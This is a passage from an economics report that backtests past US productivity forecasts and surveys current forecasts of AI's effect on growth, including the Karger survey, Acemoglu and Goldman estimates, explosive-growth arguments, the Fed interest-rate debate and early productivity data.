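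Even a long-run average can change a lot in a few years. CBO's average rose from 1.5% in 1997 to 2.2% in 2001. A few boom years can add only about 0.1 percentage points to an average covering half a century, and the rest of the rise came from the revisions, the earlier starting date and the switch to an estimated trend.

### How CBO arrived at its numbers

CBO's forecasts involved more judgment than any of the averages. In 1997 its economists disregarded the weak growth of the 1990s and assumed that productivity would grow at about the rate of the 1980s. They trimmed the forecast slightly for the later years because they expected companies to add equipment more slowly as the investment boom wound down. They also assumed that the unusually sharp fall in computer prices would end soon, but prices fell faster for several more years.

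By 2001 forecasters expected rapid progress in making IT equipment to continue for a decade, but it slowed in the mid-2000s. Computer prices were central to the boom, and CBO misjudged them in opposite directions within four years.

Growth accounting, with capital's share of income at about 0.3, breaks CBO's last two projections into their components. All figures are in percent a year or percentage points.

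| | 2001 projection | 2007 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capital | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Growth of hours worked | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Contribution of capital deepening | 0.3 × (5.2 − 1.1) = 1.2 | 0.3 × (3.7 − 0.7) = 0.9 |
| TFP growth | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Labor productivity growth | 2.7 | 2.3 |

In its 2001 projection, CBO assumed that TFP would keep growing at its 1996–2000 boom rate. It had also just raised its forecast of capital growth from 3.9% to 5.2% a year, partly because it now gave computers more weight in the capital stock.

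In 2007 CBO assumed that TFP would grow at 1.4% a year, the average since 1950. CBO's forecast for labor productivity was therefore almost the same as the long-run average, and it failed for the same reason. BLS puts TFP growth over 2004–19 at only 0.6% a year. The two TFP measures are not quite comparable, because CBO's includes gains from a more skilled workforce, which BLS counts separately. Even so, weak TFP growth probably explains most of the forecast error.

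### Why following the trend was costly

The averages of the last five and ten years did worst because the trend changed twice. In 1997 they reflected the slow years before the boom, so they were too low. In 2007 they reflected the boom, so they were too high for the slow years that followed. The half-and-half mix had part of this error at both dates.

Even infrequent changes in trend can make a ten-year forecast wrong. Since the Second World War, US productivity growth has been fast for 25 years, slow for 22, fast for nine and slow for fifteen, an average of about 18 years per period. Suppose that growth is always either 3% or 1.5%, with a 5% chance each year that it switches. The chance of at least one switch during a ten-year forecast is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

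What should a forecaster who knows that growth is now 3% predict? The long-run average of the two rates is 2.25%, so growth starts 0.75 points above it. Each year there is a 95% chance of staying on the same side of the average and a 5% chance of moving to the other, so the expected gap shrinks to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its previous size:

expected growth in year k = 2.25 + 0.75 × 0.9^k

Averaged over ten years, this comes to about 2.7%. So even a forecaster who knows the current rate exactly should predict growth only about three-fifths of the way from the long-run average to that rate. One who can't tell which era it is should lean further toward the average, and one with no idea should predict the average itself, 2.25%. This is the main argument for relying on long-run averages. It also supports using a mix of recent and long-run growth, although the mix did poorly at these dates.

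On these assumptions, the SPF panel's 2.5% in 2004 was a reasonable forecast, and the panel could have allowed for the boom's sudden end only by giving a range.

The choice of dates also favors the long-run average, since two of the three fall close to a turning point. The recent trend forecasts better in the middle of a long era. In early 1985, for example, current data show that growth had averaged about 1.5% over the previous decade, and it averaged about the same over the next. The long-run average was about 2.5%, so using it as the forecast would have been about one percentage point too high.

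The nearly complete decade since early 2017 is a further test. At its start, productivity growth had recently averaged about 1.5%, while the average since 1948 was about 2.2%. Growth since early 2017 has been about 2.0%. The table shows the errors at these two dates, calculated from today's data, and the average error over all five dates.

| Rule | Error, 1985 | Error, 2017 (so far) | Average error, five dates |
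|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last ten years | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Long-run average | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Half ten-year, half long-run | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Adding two more dates shrinks the advantage of the long-run average over the ten-year average from 0.5 points to about 0.1. The mix now does as well as the long-run average, and its error is never the largest of the three. No simple rule is much better than the others, and the typical error of 0.7 to 0.8 points is bigger than most disagreements between forecasters.

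### Ranges instead of single numbers

If a good rule still misses by 0.7 points, a forecast needs a range. A simple range runs from the slowest ten-year growth on record to the fastest. The ranges below are calculated from the averages CBO published at each date, assuming steady growth within each period CBO averaged over.

| Date | Slowest to fastest ten years (%)* | Growth that followed (%) | Did the band contain it? |
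|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7–2.5 | 2.7 | No, 0.2 points above |
| 2001 | 1.4–2.7 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2007 | 1.4–2.6 | 1.5 | Yes, near the bottom |

The bands contained the actual outcome at two of the three dates and narrowly missed it at the third, without using any theory of computers. The miss came from poor data, since today's figures for 1948–96 would give a band of about 1.5% to 2.9%. Assuming steady growth also makes the bands too narrow, because it smooths away some of the fastest and slowest decades.

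With fifty years of data, a band from the slowest decade to the fastest should contain the next decade's growth only about two-thirds of the time. This assumes that past decades and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, so that each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. With n past decades, the chance that the next one sets a new record in either direction is then 2/(n + 1). Fifty years contain five separate decades, which makes the chance 2/6. A forecaster who wants to be right nine times in ten needs a wider band.

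Müller and Watson (2016) built ranges of this kind more carefully in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*. They took quarterly data for 1947–2014 and kept only the average and twelve slow waves, which capture swings lasting about eleven years or more. They reasoned that faster movements are little help in predicting the next decade and can mislead.

Müller and Watson then had to decide how persistent the slow swings are. If growth always returns to a fixed average, good and bad years cancel out and a long forecast becomes more certain than a short one. If every shock moves the trend permanently, uncertainty grows with the horizon. Sixty-odd years of data are too few to show which is true, so they averaged over a range of cases in between.

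For labor productivity growth over ten years, the 67% forecast range was 0.8% to 2.6% and the 90% range was 0.0% to 3.2%. The 90% range is just as wide at 75 years. For growth in GDP per person, it narrows from 0.3–3.7% at ten years to 0.9–2.7% at 75. Swings in productivity growth last longer, so they take longer to cancel out.

The 67% range is close to the simple bands. It covers growth after 2001 and after 2007, but growth after 1997 was just above it. These comparisons don't test the method, because the data it used include those years. The decade after 2014 is a fairer test, and growth in that decade was roughly 1.8%, near the middle of the range.

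One decade proves little, and there are too few separate decades of economic data for a proper test. Müller and Watson instead used daily financial data, predicting the average over the next 130 days from the previous 260 and repeating this thousands of times. For stock returns, their 67% ranges contained the actual average 71% of the time. For interest rates on three-month Treasury bills, which drift for long periods, the same method's ranges contained it only 53% of the time. A more cautious version, designed to work however persistent the data were, raised that to 65%, while ranges that assumed a fixed average contained it just 11% of the time.

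The long-run average may be a good central forecast, but that last result implies that a forecaster who treats it as a fixed value to which growth must return will be far too confident.

Internet-era forecasters gave much narrower ranges, when they gave any. Gordon's 2003 range and the spread of the 2006–07 projections were both 0.6 points wide, a third of the width of Müller and Watson's 67% range. Actual growth fell below both ranges. CBO did acknowledge uncertainty about the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Uncertainty in Budget Projections*, CBO's January 2001 report described the outlook as a fan of probabilities rather than a single row of numbers.

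The 90% range of 0.8% to 2.6% is wide, since output per hour could be anywhere from 8% to 29% higher after ten years. But it can still rule out some forecasts. A forecast of 4% growth for a decade is well outside the range, and needs evidence strong enough to outweigh the whole postwar record.

### How far the backtest can be trusted

Three dates provide little evidence, especially since the decades that follow them overlap. The decades after 1997 and 2001 share six years, and those after 2001 and 2007 share four. With seven rules and so few outcomes, one rule was likely to look good by luck. For example, the return to the 1973–95 rate was exactly right in 2007 but a full point or more too low at the other two dates. The rules were also chosen by someone who knew the outcomes, although most of them are obvious candidates.

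These results might not hold in other countries. Van Ark and his co-authors found that productivity growth in the older members of the European Union fell after 1995, so a European forecaster who used the average since 1973 would have overestimated growth by almost a percentage point. A longer average would have been worse, because it would have included the rapid recovery after the Second World War. Long-run averages work best when the period they cover doesn't include a one-time episode like that.

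Lunsford and West (2023) designed a larger test, covering labor productivity and four other series in 23 mostly developed countries, with data that usually begin in the 1870s. Their forecasts start between 1918 and 1939 and extend up to fifty years ahead, which leaves about a century of outcomes to check them against. Like the averages in this backtest, their models use only past values of the series being forecast.

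Evidence from other kinds of forecasts is of limited help. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, or the facts needed to check them were hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and most forecasts had no simple baseline for comparison. Few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.

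Productivity forecasts avoid several of these problems, and anyone could have calculated the long-run average to use as a baseline. Over the three dates, the SPF median's average error was at most about a tenth of a point smaller than that baseline's.

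## What do forecasters expect from AI, and how do they get their numbers?

Forecasts of what AI will add to US growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than 25 points. Professional forecasters, who mostly extend recent growth, are near the bottom of that range. Economists who estimate how much work AI can do, and how cheaply, have reached answers as far apart as 0.07 and 1.5 points. Some people who build AI expect the whole economy to grow 10% a year or more. Nearly all of these forecasters use methods that someone also used to forecast the internet's economic effects.

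### The professionals' forecast

The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports that its panel expects productivity to grow 1.8% a year over the next ten years, up from 1.6% in the 2025 survey. The panel left its ten-year forecast of GDP growth at 2.1%, so it apparently expects slower growth in hours worked and an economy no larger, even with AI, than it expected a year earlier. The bank will next ask for a ten-year productivity forecast in early 2027.

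Little of the increase seems to come from any view about AI. Kishor notes that the panel lowered its forecast to 1.3% in the first survey after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The recovery since then is close to what a running average would give. Edge and colleagues' rule, for example, moves an estimate 11.5% of the way toward each new year's growth. Starting from the panel's 1.5% in early 2024, the rule gives 1.7% after growth of 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. This calculation uses current growth figures, which differ from those the panelists saw, but it leaves only about 0.1 points of the increase that AI might explain.

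*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that CBO expects TFP to grow 0.82% a year in 2025–29 and 1.1% in the late 2040s. TFP has grown about 1.0% a year since 2019, so any boost CBO includes for AI is too small to lift its forecast for this decade above the recent rate.

### A survey of 560 people

Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and his co-authors ran the most detailed survey of the question between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Few of the economists were famous and only about a third were based in North America, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region.

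Participants first forecast the US economy as they expected it to turn out, then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios did not specify how many companies would use it.

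Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. The table gives each group's median forecasts of average annual growth, in percent.

| | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP: economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
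| GDP: AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| GDP: superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| GDP: public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| TFP: economists | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP: AI experts | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Labor productivity: economists | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The economists forecast GDP growth of 2.5%. The nine published forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared this with cluster around 2%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is higher. But 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% average of 2021–25. The economists' TFP forecasts imply that TFP growth will be about 0.2 points above its current rate by 2030 and 0.5 points above it by 2050. In the IT boom of the late 1990s, TFP growth rose by about 0.65 points.

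Participants also gave ranges for GDP growth. The typical economist put a 10% chance on growth below 1.0% a year in 2025–29 and a 10% chance on growth above 4.0%. Assuming AI advances rapidly, the economists' range was 1.2% to 5.5% for 2025–29 and 1.0% to 7.0% for 2045–49. The AI experts' range for 2045–49 under the same assumption was 2.3% to 9.3%. In 2030 anyone can check whether growth fell inside the 2025–29 ranges, which was impossible with most internet-era forecasts. The researchers did not ask for ranges for TFP.

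The economists' forecasts for labor productivity growth were less consistent with each other than their forecasts for GDP growth. Their median productivity forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.2% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting these by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.4%, but the economists' overall forecast was 2.0%, the same as for slow progress. The same calculation for GDP gives 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast. Medians need not average out exactly, but a gap of 0.4 points suggests that many economists defaulted to the current rate of 1.9% when asked for a single productivity number.

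### Why capable AI might add so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the reasoning of the economists surveyed. Their most common argument was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others doubted that companies could build power plants, data centers and chips fast enough, or expected an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars to cancel part of the gain. Some added that AI might hurt GDP if it drove many people out of the workforce.

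Among the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, most expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems before 2030. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure by then.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a compendium of published forecasts, that disagreement about growth is "about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ over how capable AI will become, rather than over what a given level of capability would do to the economy.

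Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' GDP forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 |

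Disagreement about the economics was therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They expected rapid progress to add about one point to growth, so by a rough calculation, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario differed far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

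This result depends on who took part. Economists who think even extremely capable AI would add about a percentage point to growth will forecast similar growth however likely they think such AI is. The probability matters far more to the forecasts of someone who thinks such AI would bring 15% growth, and the survey may have included few people like that. Participants may also have pictured different things when they read the rapid scenario. The researchers concede that displaying past growth rates prominently on the survey's web page may have pulled forecasts toward those rates.

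A comparison with a separate panel supports their conclusion, though. That panel, questioned in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

### Multiplying shares by savings

Surveys collect judgments. Another way to get a number is to work out which tasks AI can do and how much money it saves on them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and his formula is a close relative of the Brookings method of adding up cost savings from the internet:

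gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task takes up 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer inputs, which is a TFP gain of about 0.2%. Acemoglu found his inputs in other people's research:

1. About 19.9% of work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that language models or software built on them could speed up substantially.
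2. A study of computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying gives 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In experiments with writing and customer service, AI cut the labor needed by about 27% on average. Labor is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, about 0.07 points a year.

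Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks with clear measures of success, and he expected smaller savings where the right answer depends on context. Allowing for that, he cut his estimate of the ten-year gain to about 0.53%.

A year earlier, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had made an estimate more than twenty times as large. They estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years after companies widely adopt it. In their baseline, recorded in Cunningham's compendium, AI replaces 7% of US workers, helps 63% and leaves 30% unaffected. They thought AI could automate about a quarter of all current work.

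Goldman did not use Acemoglu's formula, but fitting its numbers to the formula shows where the difference lies.

| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 25% |
| Average saving on that work | 14.4% | about 60% (implied) |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 15% |
| Gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 1.5 |

Goldman's share of work is about five times Acemoglu's, and its saving is about four times his. Goldman's total is slightly inflated in this comparison because it measures labor productivity, which rises by more than TFP when companies buy equipment. The implied 60% saving is so high partly because Goldman counted what displaced workers produce in their new jobs, as well as the extra work that other employees do in the time they save. Acemoglu did not count new kinds of work or faster scientific progress.

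Forecasters disagree most clearly about adoption costs. Acemoglu left out 77% of the exposed tasks because automating them would not be profitable within ten years. Briggs replied in *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, a Goldman report of June 2024, that the cost of new technologies usually falls, so companies will eventually automate many tasks that are too expensive to automate today. Both can be right, since Acemoglu's forecast stops after ten years and Goldman's forecast period starts only when most companies are using AI.

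Goldman's forecast has become more specific and, for the near term, smaller. The original forecast had no start date. Late in 2023 the bank's economists said they expected a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027. By June 2024 Briggs was forecasting a 9% gain in productivity over the following decade, about 0.9 points a year, while still expecting AI to automate a quarter of work eventually. The smaller number probably reflects slower adoption, because the decade from 2024 includes several years when most companies hardly use AI.

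Other economists' estimates fall between these. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the yearly TFP gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and Francesco Filippucci and co-authors at 0.25 to 0.6. The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by a total of only 1.5% by 2035.

Acemoglu started from the same ratings of what GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could do as Aghion and Bunel. Their forecasts differ so widely mostly because they made different assumptions about adoption and savings. The ratings are also old. Warsh said in August 2026 that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists had predicted a couple of years earlier, which makes Acemoglu's 19.9% look too low.

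### The case for 10% a year or more

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead could bring 30% or more, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. These are forecasts of GDP, which depends on hours worked as well as productivity, but longer hours could not account for growth this fast. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% annual growth, in under three at 30%, and in 28 at the 2.5% that most of Karger's respondents expect.

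The reasoning behind such numbers is older than the current AI boom. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy might grow more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. Davidson explained the speed-up with a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who supplied more labor and ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer.

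AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because an economy can build computers far faster than it can raise workers. Suppose capital earns 40% of income. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises only about 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32), and each further doubling of machines costs more relative to what it adds. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. If some of them also do research, technology improves, so output more than doubles and the next doubling arrives sooner.

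This argument needs AI to replace people in nearly everything, including research, because tasks that still need people would slow the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They judged most unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. Karger and colleagues report that the two put the chance at about 50% by 2100 if such AI exists.

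Amodei's and Acemoglu's forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Acemoglu estimated what AI much like that of 2023 would do to existing tasks over ten years, while the high forecasts assume systems that can do almost any job. But that can't explain the whole gap, because Karger's economists still expected growth of only 3.3% when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Even the AI experts expected 3.7%, rising to 5.3% by the late 2040s, which is about half the low end of Amodei's range.

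Cunningham's compendium also includes a 2023 estimate that falls between these camps. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated that AI would add 2.8 percentage points to annual US productivity growth, more than doubling it. Ten years of growth at that rate would be well outside Müller and Watson's 90% range, as would all of the double-digit forecasts.

### Greenspan's example

Interest rates depend on these forecasts, and both sides of the current argument over them cite the 1990s. After Greenspan persuaded his colleagues to hold off raising rates in September 1996, the economy grew more than 4% every year from 1997 through 2000, and inflation stayed below 2% for 17 months in a row (Fortune, 2026).

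Warsh, the current Fed chairman, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without raising inflation, which could allow lower interest rates. In July he told Congress that AI resembled "previous positive technology shocks" but was likely to be more significant, according to FedScoop. He expects a larger effect because AI may speed up the discovery of new ideas, which could keep growth high, as Rugaber reported from Warsh's speech in November.

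In that speech Warsh also described three scenarios for AI, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). AI might raise growth and spread the gains widely, raise growth but displace enough workers to increase unemployment, or disappoint investors and bring down share prices. Warsh called these illustrations, not forecasts, so no one can score them.

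His critics mostly accept that Greenspan was right in 1996 but dispute what follows from it. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, noted that Greenspan's insight justified holding off on rate increases, not slashing rates (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The inflation-adjusted rate was about 3% in 1997, considerably higher than in mid-2026, according to the St. Louis Fed, although economists also think the rate the economy can bear is lower now.

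The economist Dario Perkins added that Warsh's side ignores the "hawkish 1999/2000 variant" of Greenspan. From mid-1999 the Fed raised its main rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in less than a year, when the boom was already obvious. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) explains that once people can see a boom, investors and companies who expect to be richer spend more before the extra output exists, and prices rise. Over a longer period, faster productivity growth can also raise interest rates by making companies want to borrow and invest more, as the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, pointed out in November.

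Others object that AI is already pushing prices up. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, pointed to electricity and to memory chips, whose prices had roughly tripled because data centers were buying so many. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Warsh's argument "a forecast dressed as a framework," and Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called it a long-run bet.

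The critics have the stronger case for now, because Greenspan's argument rested on inflation that was drifting down while pay accelerated. In October 2026 inflation accelerated instead and smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, and in November many of Warsh's colleagues signaled support for further rate increases. Warsh could still be right about AI and productivity, since a construction boom would raise chip and electricity prices whether or not the data centers eventually pay off. But a central banker who cuts rates because of AI would be relying on productivity growth that has yet to arrive, whereas Greenspan saw signs of growth that had already happened.

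### Internet-era counterparts

Most current methods have a close match among the forecasts of the 1990s and early 2000s.

| AI forecast | How forecasters reached it | Internet-era counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, 1.8%; CBO | Recent growth, revised slowly | The same forecasters, 1997–2007 |
| Acemoglu, 0.07 points; Goldman Sachs, 1.5 points | Share of work affected times savings | Rivlin and Litan's sector studies; Goldman Sachs, 2001 |
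| Economists who expect slow adoption | Lags of earlier technologies | David's dynamo |
| Amodei, 10–15%; Aschenbrenner, 30% | Technology that speeds its own progress | "The Long Boom"; Ray Kurzweil, 2001 |
| Warsh | Productivity gains that keep inflation low | Greenspan, 1996 |

Among AI forecasts, the task-based estimates most closely match those of the internet era. Like the Brookings researchers, Acemoglu counted savings on work that already exists. Rivlin put the internet's total gain at 1.25% to 2.5% over five years, and Acemoglu expects less than that from AI over ten. Goldman, by contrast, forecast a 5% gain in output from online trade between companies and a larger gain, 15% in productivity, from AI.

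DeLong and Summers argued that computers would take a growing share of spending. Similar reasoning now supports caution about AI. Filippucci and his co-authors consider the opposite case, in which AI makes some services very cheap but people don't buy much more of them. Spending then shifts toward work that AI has hardly improved, and national growth slows.

The nearest counterpart to the highest forecasts is the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argued that technology improves at an accelerating rate. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, he turned this into a numerical theory of economic growth in a January 2001 essay but was more reluctant to forecast GDP in his later book. "The Long Boom" is a looser match because its forecast did not rely on machines doing research.

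No one in the 1990s ran a real counterpart to the Karger survey, asking hundreds of people how fast the economy would grow if the internet succeeded, how likely it was to succeed, and how unsure they were of the answer.

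## Has AI shown up in the productivity figures yet?

AI has probably shown up in the productivity figures, but only a little. US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but the pickup began before companies were using generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. A measure that excludes gains from extra equipment and harder work barely grew in the year to early 2026. Industry and company data give some hints of an AI effect, mostly in the businesses closest to the technology.

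### Output per hour and TFP disagree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on December 8 that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, while hours worked grew only 0.2%. The table shows these figures alongside two measures of TFP, in percent a year.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
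|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| Output per hour | Since the end of 2019 | 2.3 |
| Output per hour | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| TFP, BLS | 2025 | 0.8 |
| TFP, San Francisco Fed, adjusted for utilization | Year to the first quarter of 2026 | 0.07 |

The last figure appears in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Output per hour grew about 2.5% over the same four quarters.

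Labor productivity grows faster than adjusted total factor productivity when workers have more capital per hour worked, when the workforce becomes more skilled, or when companies use their workers and machines more intensively. In the year to early 2026, these three factors accounted for nearly all of the 2.5% growth in labor productivity.

Suppose the bakery makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours during a slow year, when its staff spend part of each day waiting for orders. When customers return, the same people bake 1,030 loaves in the same hours with the same ovens. Labor productivity and ordinary TFP both rise 3%, but the bakery has not found a better way to make bread, so adjusted TFP does not change. Nobody measures effort directly, so the adjustment is an estimate too.

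Capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour worked, can rise without an investment boom when hiring slows. Luck calculates that labor input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19. If capital had kept growing at its old pace and earned 40% of income, that would have added 0.4 × 1.3, or about 0.5 points a year, to labor productivity growth. He finds that capital growth slowed too, so the actual contribution is smaller.

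### The comparison with 1996

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster note a similar gap at the start of the internet boom. Labor productivity began to pull ahead of adjusted TFP around the middle of 1996, and several years of fast growth followed.

One statistical model sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the chance that the economy is now in a high one. With data through the end of 2025, it gave a 57% chance based on labor productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. The model behaved much the same way on data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising, the one based on labor productivity was higher, and neither was conclusive. The 1990s data used in this test had already been revised for years, so forecasters at the time faced even more uncertainty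 than the test suggests.

The exercise shows that weak TFP today does not rule out a boom, since the same model would have given inconclusive results in 1997. It is much weaker evidence that a boom is coming, because it rests on only one earlier episode and a hiring slowdown can open the same gap.

Luck argues that the present looks more like the recovery from the 2009 recession than the late 1990s. Output grew about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3%, while hours worked also rose. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace and growth in hours has slowed. Luck attributes that slowdown to companies shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021, which would raise productivity only once.

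The output comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a technology boom as large as the internet boom would come with much slower output growth today. Hours grew 1.7% a year in the 1990s but have grown only 0.4% a year since 2019, partly because the population is aging and immigration has fallen. For output to grow 5% a year now, productivity would have to grow about 4.6% a year, far faster than it did in the internet boom.

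Luck's evidence on industries is harder to answer. Growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted neither slower growth in hours nor faster growth in productivity. But the detailed industry data on productivity end in 2024, so his test can only rule out large effects before then.

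### What AI may have added so far

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington research organization, dates the faster growth from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. At that time, spending on AI was tiny relative to the economy. He points to the burst of job changes and new businesses as the pandemic eased, though he thinks AI could be contributing by now.

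Four economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. AI use is growing quickly among companies, but most still use it lightly or not at all. The economists did most of this work in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. They also think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

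Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said at a seminar in July that labor productivity had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He said AI may have added about half a percentage point in total over that time. Feng (2026) reported his remarks in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in an article titled *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?").

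Furman's estimate is only slightly more hopeful than the Fed staff's conclusion. If productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019, output per hour would now be about 5% lower than it is. Furman's half point would account for roughly a tenth of that difference. Spread over the three years since companies began using generative AI in earnest, it comes to less than 0.2 points a year. That is still large compared with Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over a decade, though Furman was talking about labor productivity.

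Furman was more cautious in November. He wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that you can see signs of higher productivity from AI if you squint, but that they are "debatable and not large."

Other economists disagree more sharply. Before the third-quarter figures were released, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP and that TFP had fallen in 2026. Brynjolfsson argued in February that a productivity liftoff had begun and that companies were starting to benefit from their earlier investments. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) referred in its headline to productivity "doubling in 2025." BLS now puts productivity growth that year at 2.2%, about one and a half times the 2007–19 rate and lower than in 2024.

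### Industries and companies

If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be speeding up most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its companies using AI, weighted by employment. Sectors that used AI more tended to speed up more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Excluding retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, makes the link more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient data point is risky.

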